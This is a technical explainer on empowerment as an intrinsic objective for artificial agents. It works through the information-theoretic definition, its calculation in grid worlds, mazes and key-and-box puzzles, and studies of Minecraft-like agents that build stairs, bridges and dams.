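# How empowerment-driven artificial agents behave, and what this shows about intrinsic objectives

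## What empowerment measures and how an agent follows it

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can determine what it will later perceive, expressed in bits. The agent can be anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a simulated world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment in 2005 as a general guide to behaviour. They suggested in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that a creature or machine with nothing particular to do should move towards situations in which it could do many different things.

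Artificial agents normally work for a reward, a number that a designer attaches to success at some task, such as points in a game or metres walked. An agent that follows empowerment instead computes a number from its own actions and observations, which makes empowerment an *intrinsic objective*. Such agents have nonetheless done things that look purposeful. In *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), an agent controlling a cart with a hinged pole on top kept the pole upright. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents trained in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, collected materials, made tools and built crude shelters. Neither group of researchers had written those goals into the agents. Whether they had supplied them indirectly is harder to settle, and depends on exactly what empowerment measures.

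### An agent with no task

Klyubin and colleagues began by objecting that a designer who wants a system to adapt has to write a new utility function, a formula that ranks situations from worse to better, for each system and each task. Organisms seem to use something more general. One candidate is homeostasis, which holds body temperature or blood sugar within limits, but only the mechanism is general, because each species has evolved its own list of variables to hold steady.

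*Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, compares some of these specialised measures: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the money in a person's account. More sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places, higher rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money buys options of most kinds. The model for a common measure was "mobility" in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player at a given moment. Othello strategy improved sharply once players discovered it.

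Empowerment depends on how many situations an agent can reliably bring about and tell apart, not on how many actions it has. An agent with a hundred actions controls nothing if it perceives the same result whichever it takes, and has only two options if it can reliably produce just two results that it can tell apart. Whether two results differ depends on the observer. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result for someone who checks only the page number, but different results for someone who also feels the hand move. Klyubin and colleagues therefore count only differences that the agent's own sensors register. If a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient never perceives any effect of it, even indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

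### Control in bits

Information theory already had the tools for this. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a random outcome: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome with ten equally likely values has 3.32. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

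Here A is an action and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S for someone who does not know what the agent did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty for someone who does. Belikov's (2026) tutorial, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that when an agent maximises the difference, the first term favours varied outcomes and the second favours predictable ones.

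As a measure of control, mutual information has the drawback that it depends on how the agent happens to behave. An agent that always presses the same button produces no variation, so its actions and observations share no information, even if all the other buttons work perfectly well. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence. Engineers use it for telephone lines and radio links, where it is the most information that the receiver can get about the sender's message, over all the ways in which the sender might choose messages. Klyubin and colleagues took the agent's actions as the message, its later sensor reading as the received signal, and the world in between as the line. For a sequence of n actions that starts in state s and ends with observation s′, n-step empowerment is

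E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(a₁…aₙ ; s′ | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences, with the world's response to each sequence held fixed. The number n is the *horizon*. In this version, the agent reads its sensor only once, at the end.

Belikov gives an example that shows why the formula must condition on s. An agent always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions and its location carry a good deal of information about each other, but within either room the action never varies, so it carries no information about what comes next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the subject's first years, guard against a related error by requiring that the probabilities come from intervention, which means making the agent act and watching the result. Actions and observations that merely occur together may have a common cause.

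The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It starts with all action sequences equally likely and computes how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It then raises the probability of the most distinctive sequences, lowers that of the others, and repeats until the answer stops changing. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so exact calculation is practical only in small worlds.

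### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S), the entropy of the outcomes. This entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and some choice of probabilities over the action sequences always makes them so. With N distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is therefore log₂ N bits, and doubling N adds one bit.

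Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent on an unbounded grid that can move in four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. This number is the same from every starting cell, so an empowerment-driven agent has no reason to go anywhere on this grid.

Walls change that. In a room of 5 by 5 cells, suppose the agent has the same five actions, a horizon of two, and a sensor that reports its position. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. There are 25 two-step action sequences, but many end in the same cell. The table gives the number of different cells the agent can reach from each starting cell.

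| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

From the centre the agent can reach 13 cells, which gives an empowerment of 3.70 bits. From the middle of an edge it can reach 9 cells, or 3.17 bits, and from a corner only 6, or 2.58 bits. Walls lower these values by blocking moves, although the formula has no term for walls or for the centre.

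The centre cell also shows what the maximisation contributes. Of the 25 sequences, 5 return the agent to where it started, while only 1 leads to each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line. If the agent picks every sequence with equal probability, the endpoints are therefore unevenly likely, and the mutual information is 3.54 bits. Shifting probability towards the rarer endpoints raises it to 3.70 bits.

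### When the outcome is partly luck

Randomness makes outcomes more varied without giving the agent more control over them, and the second term of the mutual information subtracts this added variety. For example, an agent might choose left or right but end up on the opposite side one time in ten. If it chooses each direction equally often, it ends up on each side half the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the choice is known, which is 0.47 bits for 90:10 odds. Empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the choice always worked.

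If the environment randomly swaps an agent's choice between two actions half the time, the agent's empowerment falls to zero. If it swaps the choice every time, empowerment returns to 1 bit, because the agent can still determine the outcome by choosing the opposite action. A screen of random static changes constantly, but it adds nothing to the empowerment of an agent whose actions do not affect the picture.

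### From measuring control to acting on it

The agent does not carry out the action sequences in the formula, and it does not act with the probabilities that achieve the maximum. Klyubin and colleagues suggest picturing the agent as an empty shell, without its controller, and surveying the movements it could make. Belikov points out that, strictly speaking, an agent cannot maximise empowerment, because the value for a given state depends on the dynamics of the world and the available actions, not on the agent's *policy* (the rule by which it picks its actions). The agent can go to states where the value is high, and this is what "empowerment maximisation" usually means.

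Empowerment ranks states but doesn't specify how to reach the good ones, so the agent needs a separate rule for choosing actions. The simplest rule is greedy. For each available action, the agent works out the next state and computes its empowerment, then takes the action that leads to the highest value. In the 5 by 5 room, an agent that starts in a corner, with 6 reachable cells, steps along the wall to a cell with 8. It then moves inward through cells with 11 and 12 to the centre, which has 13, and stays there because no other action leads to a higher value. It takes a shortest route to the centre, although it has no representation of a centre. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the greedy agent compares the expected empowerment of the next state. Klyubin and colleagues used the greedy rule to control their cart and pole, looking one step ahead to choose an action and ten steps further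 to compute the empowerment of each possible next state.

A greedy agent climbs the nearest slope and stops at the top. Suppose that it stands in a small room worth 3 bits, from which a corridor of two cells, worth 2 bits each, leads to a hall worth 4. The first step out lowers the value, so the agent never leaves. Planning gets round this by treating empowerment as a reward and adding it up over time. Ji and colleagues define their empowerment-seeking policy as the one with the largest expected value of

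Σ γᵗ E(sₜ)

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. In the example, staying is worth 3/(1 − γ), and leaving is worth 2 + 2γ + 4γ²/(1 − γ). Leaving comes out ahead when γ exceeds about 0.71. A patient agent walks to the hall and an impatient one remains in the small room, with the same measure of control in both cases and the same map.

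Klyubin and colleagues note that changing the agent itself can also raise empowerment. If sensors use up resources, evolution for empowerment would remove the eyes of an animal living in a place with no light. But if the animal can produce a flash of light, it would keep both that ability and its eyes, whether or not the flash is useful.

### Potential and effective empowerment

The 2005 definition of empowerment measures what an agent could do. Much of the later work measures what an agent's actual behaviours achieve, often under the same name. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a hiker. A hiker who stays at the peak has high *potential empowerment* because every trail is open. When a hiker sets off from the peak down one of many trails, *effective empowerment* measures how much the choice of trail determines where the hiker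 ends up. They credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis, which used the term "actualized empowerment".

Effective empowerment is the mutual information for one given set of behaviours, and potential empowerment is the largest value that any set could achieve from the same state, hence the "max" in its formula. At the centre of the 5 by 5 room, an agent that always walks two cells north has an effective empowerment of zero. If it picks evenly among walking two cells north, south, east or west, it has 2 bits, and if it picks evenly among all 25 sequences, it has the 3.54 bits worked out above. The cell's potential empowerment is 3.70 bits in all three cases.

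Any set of behaviours therefore gives a lower limit on a state's potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues train a repertoire of distinguishable behaviours, use the information it transmits to estimate the state's potential empowerment, and train a second policy to seek states where the estimate is high. Skill-learning methods train only the repertoire, usually from a fixed starting point. They maximise effective empowerment or a closely related quantity, but do not send the agent to states with more options.

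The terms "effective" and "potential" empowerment are still used loosely. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adopts effective empowerment and illustrates it with two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. By its account, the agent with the key has higher effective empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. This is right if one computes the mutual information over an assumed distribution of actions that includes using the key. If one computes it over behaviours that never use the key, the key adds no bits, and the example fits potential empowerment better.

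In the original formula, the agent chooses all n actions in advance and carries them out without using new observations. Such sequences are *open-loop*. Under a *closed-loop* policy, the agent uses each new observation to choose its next action. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, the agent can reach the same number of states either way, but when chance is involved, the difference can change the agent's empowerment. For example, an agent might have two buttons, one that sends it left and one that sends it right, with a coin toss deciding which is which and a lamp briefly showing the result before the agent presses. If the agent chooses a button in advance, it ends up on a random side, so its open-loop empowerment over its final position is zero. If it watches the lamp first, it can choose its side, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

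Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would add greatly to the computation, although Capdepuy had already worked out an example in which feedback increased empowerment. Ji and colleagues use the closed-loop version, which includes feedback. They replace the action sequence with a label z that selects a reactive policy, which they call a *skill*. They also replace step n with a random stopping time, and the discount factor sets how far off that time tends to be. Potential empowerment is then the greatest mutual information obtainable between the label and the state at that time. This is arguably a more accurate measure for a learning agent, since it counts what the agent could do by responding to what it observes.

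### Curiosity, and the designer's choices

Common forms of curiosity, another intrinsic objective, reward an agent when its predictions fail or when an observation improves its model of the world. Novelty seeking rewards it for reaching states it has seldom visited. These rewards tend to shrink as the world becomes familiar, whereas empowerment at the centre of the room is 3.70 bits on every visit. But empowerment gives an agent no incentive to explore. An agent with high empowerment where it stands has no reason to move, even if it knows little of its surroundings, so Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

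Empowerment depends on parameters that are not always minor, although Klyubin and colleagues also call it universal and task-independent, "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters". Before an agent can maximise empowerment, someone has to choose its actions, its sensors and their resolution, and the time horizon, and provide the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows each action. In most of their experiments, Klyubin and colleagues used a "detachable" model of the world, which let them return the agent to a situation and try other actions. An agent without such a model has to learn one or estimate its empowerment from experience.

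Small changes in these choices can remove the behaviour. If the sensor of the agent in the 5 by 5 room also records every action taken, all 25 action sequences end in different observations. Empowerment is then log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, in every cell, so the agent has no reason to leave its corner. With the original sensor, a horizon of eight steps also gives 4.64 bits everywhere, because the agent can reach all 25 cells from any starting cell.

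The designer may also pick *target variables*, the part of the state over which to compute empowerment. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues computed it over the agent's inventory alone. They left out health, hunger and thirst because empowerment over those would also have counted skills that lower the agent's health. The inventory records what the agent has gathered and made, so this choice also gave gathering and making a direct value in bits.

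## Rooms, mazes and doorways in small grids

The simplest worlds for studying where empowerment leads an agent are grids in which it controls only its own position. A researcher who knows the result of every move can calculate the empowerment of each cell and map the values. The older studies only produce this map and do not train or run an agent. The map shows the ranking of cells that follows from the objective, without errors from training.

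### A maze of a hundred cells

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues studied an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, with walls between some of them. The agent could step into a neighbouring cell if no wall blocked the way, and its sensor reported its position. They calculated the agent's empowerment at horizons of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. Each move had only one possible outcome, so empowerment in bits converts directly into the number of cells the agent could reach.

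| Horizon | Lowest value in the maze | Highest value in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) |

The one-step map shows only how many walls surround each cell, from dead ends with a single exit to cells open on all four sides. In ten steps, an agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells from the best cell and about 23 from the worst, so the values reflect the layout of most of the maze.

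Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with the average length of the shortest paths from that cell to all the others. The cell with the lowest average is a good place to wait for someone who might have to go anywhere in the maze at short notice. Empowerment fell as average distance rose, and they describe the two as "roughly anti-correlated", but they give only a scatter plot and no correlation coefficient.

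Some agreement was bound to appear, because the two measures are arithmetically related. A cell four steps away is out of reach at horizons of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is four horizons. If one counts the cells still out of reach at each horizon and adds up the counts, the total is therefore the sum of all the distances. With g cells in the grid and an n-step empowerment of E(n) bits, the agent can reach 2^E(n) cells, so

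sum of distances = Σ (g − 2^E(n)), over n = 0, 1, 2, …

In the empty 5 by 5 room, an agent at the centre has 24, 20, 12 and 4 cells out of reach at horizons 0 to 3. These counts add up to 60, which is the total number of steps from the centre to each of the other cells, or an average of 2.5 per cell. From a corner, the total is 100 steps and the average is 4.2. Average distance therefore combines the empowerment values for every horizon, whereas the ten-step map uses only one. In the maze, one horizon is a fair substitute for all of them, but this depends on the maze and the horizon chosen.

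Klyubin and colleagues point out that adding a predator to the maze would not change the average distances but could change empowerment.

### The same comparison on larger graphs

*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) made the comparison in two much larger worlds, each represented as a graph with states as nodes and moves as links. The second measure was *closeness centrality*, which network analysts use to find important nodes. It is the inverse of a node's average distance to the others, so it is high for nodes that are close to the rest of the graph. Calculating it requires the whole graph, whereas empowerment requires only the part within the agent's horizon. The aim was to find out how well the local measure reflects the global one.

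Their first world was a grid containing a box that the agent could push. This world had 419,121 states, and they computed empowerment at 3, 5 and 7 steps. The second was a scale-free network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few, as on the World Wide Web. They computed empowerment there at every horizon from 2 to 7 steps.

Anthony and colleagues report a strong correlation between empowerment and centrality in both worlds, but again they support it with scatter plots and give no coefficients. The plots also show where the correlation is weak or absent. In the box world, empowerment is the same everywhere that the box is out of reach, although centrality still varies there. In the network, an agent with a long horizon can reach almost every node from almost any start, so empowerment reaches its maximum and the correlation weakens among the most central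 nodes.

The box result does not seem to depend on how the graph was built. The original grid was infinite, so it was cut off at 20, 25 or 30 steps from the start, and the centrality values from the three versions were close to proportional. In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, Anthony (2017) repeated the calculation from two other starting positions and found the same pattern.

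The thesis also describes a case where the correlation would probably fail. If dozens of boxes stood at equal intervals, the most central position would be in the middle of them all. But if the agent's horizon reached only the nearest box, empowerment would have many small peaks of equal height, and the agent could settle on any of them.

### Horizons that are too short or too long

Anthony calls the failure at short horizons "blindness" and the one at long horizons "boredom". Both occur in the empty 5 by 5 room, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. The table shows how many cells the agent can reach from each of three starting points, and how many starting cells share the highest value.

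| Horizon | From the centre | From the middle of an edge | From a corner | Cells sharing the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 19 | 5 |
| 6 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| 8 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At a horizon of one step, all nine interior cells have the same empowerment. A greedy agent that starts in a corner takes two steps to reach the first cell that doesn't touch a wall and has no reason to go further, so it avoids walls without seeking the centre. At horizons of two, three and four steps, the centre alone has the highest empowerment. At longer horizons, cells farther and farther from the centre tie with it, until at eight steps every cell has the same value. At seven steps, an agent that starts in a corner moves one cell along the wall and can stop there.

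Empowerment sends an agent to the middle of a room only for a range of horizons. In a square room w cells wide, where w is odd, the centre alone has the highest empowerment for horizons from (w − 1)/2 to w − 1 steps. For a room 101 cells wide, that range is 50 to 100 steps. A designer who wants this behaviour has to choose a horizon that suits the size of the room.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that an agent in an unknown world could start with the shortest horizon and lengthen it only if it sees nothing it can influence. That would help an agent surrounded by empty space. In the 5 by 5 room, however, empowerment already differs between cells at a horizon of one step, so the agent would keep that horizon and stop at any of the nine interior cells.

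Another weakness is that the count gives every endpoint the same weight. Anthony describes two states from which an agent can reach equally many places in three steps. The places reachable from the first state are all dead ends, while those reachable from the second lead to further options. Three-step empowerment is the same in both states, so a greedy agent has no reason to prefer the second.

### Computing the capacity

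If moves sometimes fail, counting cells is not enough, and the calculation needs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Its input is p(s′ | a), the probability that action sequence a ends in state s′. It then searches for the best probabilities p(a) with which to choose among the sequences:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability p(a).
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: q(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a), summed over the sequences.
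3. Give each sequence a score for how far its outcomes differ from that overall distribution: D(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / q(s′)], summed over the outcomes.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2^D(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the highest score and the average score, weighted by p(a), are almost equal.

The capacity lies between the average score, which is the mutual information for the current probabilities, and the highest score. When the two scores are equal, the algorithm has found the capacity, which is the empowerment.

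Suppose an agent can stay where it is, which always works, or jump to another cell, which works half the time and otherwise leaves it in place. If both actions are equally likely, staying scores 0.415 bits and jumping 0.208, for an average of 0.311. The first update lowers the probability of jumping from 50 to 46 per cent. Further updates lower it to 40 per cent, where both actions score 0.322 bits, which is the agent's empowerment.

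In a deterministic world, one update is enough. At the centre of the 5 by 5 room, with a horizon of two, the sequences that return the agent to its starting cell score 2.32 bits each at first, and those that end two steps away in a straight line score 4.64. After one update, all 13 endpoints are equally likely and every sequence scores 3.70 bits.

The calculation is difficult because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps: 25 for two steps, 3,125 for five and 9,765,625 for ten. Each update has to go through every sequence, and the whole calculation has to be repeated for every cell. For a grid of 100 cells, a ten-step calculation would involve almost a billion sequences, although each would end in one of the same 100 cells. A room 101 cells wide needs at least 50 steps for its centre to stand out, which means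 about 10³⁵ sequences per cell.

Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment in a uniform grid grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. In an open grid, going from five steps to ten multiplies the number of possible action sequences by 3,125 but raises empowerment from 5.93 to just 7.79 bits.

If nothing is random, one can mark the cells reachable within one step, then two, and so on, and count them instead of listing every action sequence. Anthony and colleagues used a formula of this kind, which let them handle 400,000 nodes. If there is any randomness, this shortcut doesn't work, and exact calculation is feasible only for short horizons, few actions and small worlds.

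### Doorways

A doorway's value depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks. Suppose two rooms of 3 by 3 cells are separated by a wall with a one-cell doorway in the middle, making 19 cells in all. In one step, an agent in the doorway can reach 3 cells, including its own, while an agent in the middle of either room can reach 5. In two steps, the counts are 9 and 10. In three, the doorway gives access to more cells, 15 compared with 11, and in four it gives access to all 19, compared with 14 from the middle of a room. An agent that looks one or two steps ahead would therefore settle inside a room, and one that looks three or four steps ahead would settle in the doorway.

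In October 2026, Ji and colleagues reported calculations for 8 by 8 grids with internal walls, using their closed-loop version of empowerment with its random stopping time. The stopping time averages one step with a discount factor of 0.5, and in half of all cases it comes before the agent has moved. With a factor of 0.95, it averages 19 steps.

At 0.5, the shorter horizon, one of Ji and colleagues' maps has its highest values at a central door, and the other has them in the middle of each side of the room. The second map fits the pattern of the two small rooms, but the first shows that a short timescale doesn't always favour the interior, so the layout of the walls matters too. At 0.95, the high values are at the door, wherever it is. In the open grid, the maximum was at the centre. Ji and colleagues explain that in a doorway, choosing between skills such as going left and going right makes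 a large difference to how soon the agent reaches each part of the grid. They also prove a general connection between empowerment and central states.

A random stopping time also reduces the problem of boredom. Ji and colleagues found that the centre of the empty 5 by 5 room still ranked highest with a discount factor of 0.95, even though the average stopping time is more than twice the fixed horizon at which all cells rank equally. Some stopping times are short, so a cell from which the agent can reach others quickly still has an advantage. An agent going from the centre to a corner needs four steps and arrives before the stopping time in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for the eight steps between opposite corners.

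These maps are slightly less exact than the older ones. A reactive policy specifies an action for every cell, so with five actions the 5 by 5 room has 5²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Ji and colleagues therefore sampled policies by drawing 500 random reward functions for each starting cell in that room and using a solver to find the best behaviour for each function. They treated these behaviours as the available skills and used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best probabilities for choosing among them. Because the sample leaves out some skills, the values are lower limits on the true empowerment. The missing skills are unlikely to hide a pronounced peak, but they could reverse the order of two cells with nearly equal values.

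### From a map to an agent

Ji and colleagues also trained an agent in the 5 by 5 room. They calculated the value of each cell in advance and gave it to the agent as a reward. The agent then used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After 200,000 updates, it had learned to go to the centre. It learned only the route, because the values came from a solver that used the complete rules of the grid.

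Calculating the empowerment of a single state requires knowing what would follow from every possible sequence of moves, but an agent in the world can't keep returning to the same moment to try them all. Anthony calls this the "God view" problem. He notes that an imperfect model can still be useful, and researchers have since reproduced empowerment maps of this kind with neural networks trained on samples. But the agent has to try an unfamiliar action to learn about it, and the consequences may be irreversible.

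Since empowerment gives the agent no incentive to explore, its model may also stay incomplete. Suppose the agent in the world of two small rooms has explored one room and the doorway, and its model treats everything beyond as blocked. With a horizon of three steps, it counts 10 reachable cells from the middle of its room and 8 from the doorway, while the true numbers are 11 and 15. So the agent stays in the middle of its room and never finds the second one.

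## Keys, boxes, lava and building blocks

An agent in an empty grid can change only its own position. If the grid contains a box, a key or a loose block, the agent can also change its surroundings, sometimes in ways that open up places it couldn't reach before. Objects also make empowerment harder to calculate because they add states. A room of 25 cells has 25 states with only the agent in it, but 600 with a box added. Researchers have calculated exact values only for the smallest worlds. In larger ones, they have sampled possible futures in a simulator or trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from the agent's experience.

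### What a box adds

An agent stands next to a box on an unbounded grid, with the usual five actions and a horizon of two steps. If the box is movable, walking into it pushes it one cell further. The table gives the number of different outcomes the agent can produce, depending on what its sensor registers.

| | Agent's position only | Positions of agent and box | Box's position only |
|---|---|---|---|
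| Box out of reach | 13 (3.70 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| Fixed box next to the agent | 11 (3.46 bits) | 11 (3.46 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| Movable box next to the agent | 13 (3.70 bits) | 16 (4.00 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |

A fixed box is only an obstacle, and it puts two cells out of the agent's reach. The agent can push a movable box out of the way, so an agent that senses only its own position can reach the same 13 cells as in the open and has no reason to go near the box. If the sensor also registers the box, three of those cells count twice, because the agent can end up in them with the box either pushed or still in its old place. The agent then has a reason to seek out the box, although the physics of the world hasn't changed.

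An object left out of the sensed state has no value of its own to the agent. It may still be valuable if it affects where the agent can go, as a key does.

### Keys and the horizon

Suppose the doorway between the two 3 by 3 rooms described earlier is locked. The key starts in one of the rooms, in a corner farthest from the doorway, and picking it up takes one action. The sensor registers only the agent's position. With a horizon of four steps, an agent in the middle of that room can reach 9 cells without the key and 14 with it, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits without the key and 3.81 bits with it.

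Whether a greedy agent fetches the key depends on the horizon. At four steps, the agent never has time to pick up the key and reach the doorway, since this takes five steps even from the key's own cell. It can reach the same 9 cells from everywhere in the room, so it has no reason to walk towards the key. At eight steps, the values form a slope:

| Steps from the agent to the key | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
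|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells within reach | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The agent now moves towards the key from any cell in the room. Picking it up raises the count to 19, the total number of cells in this world. In a larger room, a key well beyond the horizon would again make no difference, however much it opened.

A key that opens nothing can still raise empowerment if the sensor also registers whether the agent is holding it, because the agent can then bring about some of its outcomes both with and without the key.

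Ji and colleagues used the method from their empty room to solve a 5 by 5 grid with walls and a useful key. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and the key lies at the top, four steps away. The key lets the agent enter regions that are otherwise closed to it. A discount factor of 0.99 put the random stopping time at 99 steps on average, far longer than any trip in this grid. The trained agent walked up the hallway, picked up the key and returned to the central cell. It had not stopped there on its way to the key, because the centre offers more options once the agent holds the key.

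### Digging and building with a simulator

*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world of cubes inspired by Minecraft. Each cube is empty, full of earth or occupied by the agent. The agent has 12 actions: it can step in four directions, take or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It carries one block at a time. It automatically climbs obstacles one block high, and it falls if nothing supports it. Blocks of earth stay wherever the agent puts them, even in mid-air.

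Salge, Glackin and Polani studied this world in more detail in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). Their agent has the exact rules of the world. It follows the greedy rule, comparing the 15-step empowerment of the states its 12 actions lead to. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of 15 actions, so the agent tries 1,000 random ones and counts the different places where it ends up. The logarithm of this count is its estimate of empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this method *sparse sampling*. It relies on the world being deterministic, so that reaching a place once proves the agent can reach it reliably.

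If a random sequence ends in place s with probability p(s), then m samples find on average

Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ]

places, summed over all the places within reach. With 1,000 samples, the agent is almost certain to find a place to which one sequence in 100 leads. It has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one to which a single sequence in 10,000 leads. The estimate is therefore never too high, and it falls furthest short where outcomes are hard to reach.

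The sampling makes the agent favour states whose outcomes it can reach by many routes, so its objective differs slightly from empowerment. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, since such an agent loses less if one route is blocked. The sampling also adds noise to the choice of action, which can move a greedy agent off a poor local maximum where it would otherwise stop.

In the 2013 version, which used 10,000 samples, earth filled the lower half of a world 3 cubes wide, 3 deep and 10 high. After about 100 steps, the empowerment-driven agent had turned some of the earth into a staircase to the upper levels. An agent that acted at random barely changed the ground. When earth filled the whole world, the empowerment-driven agent dug tunnels and destroyed the blocks it removed.

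In both studies, the estimate counts only where the agent ends up. The arrangement of the blocks has no value of its own, but a staircase gives the agent more places to go. Salge and Polani point out that building a staircase differs from walking to the centre of a maze. If a similar agent replaced the first one, it could use the staircase straight away, but it would gain nothing from the first agent's walk.

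What the agent builds depends on its body. Salge and colleagues put three agents with the same controller into a world 8 cubes high, with 5 levels of earth, and let each act for 1,000 turns:

- The climbing agent usually dug down first and then used the blocks to build stairs. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700.
- The flying agent had no use for blocks. It dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the earth, often leaving the corners standing because clearing them would have gained it too little.
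- The third agent could not climb at all and usually stayed where it was, since it would have been unable to get out of any hole it dug. Its estimate still counted the places to which it could have dug, although it never went there.

Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each world would offer to the other two bodies. The climbing agent's finished world suited a climber best, and the flying agent's suited a flyer best. The non-climbing agent had the least empowerment in most worlds, including its own. The researchers present one representative world for each body and don't count how often each result occurred, so the study is stronger evidence for the contrast between the bodies than for any particular structure.

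### Bridges, caves and dams

Salge and colleagues then added lava, which kills an agent in any neighbouring cube. A dead agent's move commands have no effect, so every sequence of commands ends in the same place and empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. The agent therefore avoids death without a separate penalty for dying. This works because the designers decided that a dead agent can't move.

In the first lava world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the ground. The agent usually picked up a block near the stream, placed it over the lava and crossed, and the bridge was in place within 50 turns. Building the bridge takes several actions, but the agent compares only the states one action ahead. With a block in hand, more of its 15-step action sequences lead across the stream, so picking up the block raises the empowerment estimate, much as picking up the key does in the two rooms.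 Standing at the right spot with the block raises it again.

In the second, lava started in the corner opposite the agent and spread over the surface every five turns. At first the agent moved to the middle and dug or placed blocks without much pattern. The estimates for its actions were all between 55 and 65 reachable places, so sampling noise could easily change their order. Once the lava came close, the estimates for safe and dangerous actions differed more, and the agent usually settled on one of three solutions. Most often it made an island by putting down a block and standing on it, and sometimes it did nothing more. Less often it dug a hole, covered it and dug tunnels underneath, which left it with more options than the island did. In other runs it stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. The starting position was always the same, so the differences came from the sampling. In about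 50 trials, the agent never touched the lava.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent away from it. They argue that such an agent would not then have enlarged its cave, and that a designer would have had to reward bridges, caves and stairs separately. This is a fair point about the reward, but much of the agent's competence came from the simulator, which predicted exactly how lava would spread before the agent had encountered any.

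### Sokoban and Pac-Man

Anthony also gave his agents an explicit model of the world, but he wanted them to recognise when two action sequences amount to the same plan. His thesis introduces *strategic affinity*, which compares two sequences by the states the agent can reach after each. For example, suppose an agent on an open grid can take up to two more steps after finishing a sequence. If the sequence took it two cells east, it can reach 13 cells. It could also reach 8 of these from one cell east of its starting point, but only 1 from two cells west. The two eastward sequences therefore belong to one strategy and the westward sequence to another.

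Anthony combined this measure with earlier extensions of empowerment, including one that keeps only the action sequences that contribute most and joins them into longer ones. The result, which he called *soft-horizon empowerment*, evaluates actions as well as states. He used it to show that an agent in a world based on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, can pick out strategically different actions, and that an agent in a prey game inspired by Pac-Man can choose its actions without a goal. He describes the behaviours as "intuitive" and similar to what a person might try.

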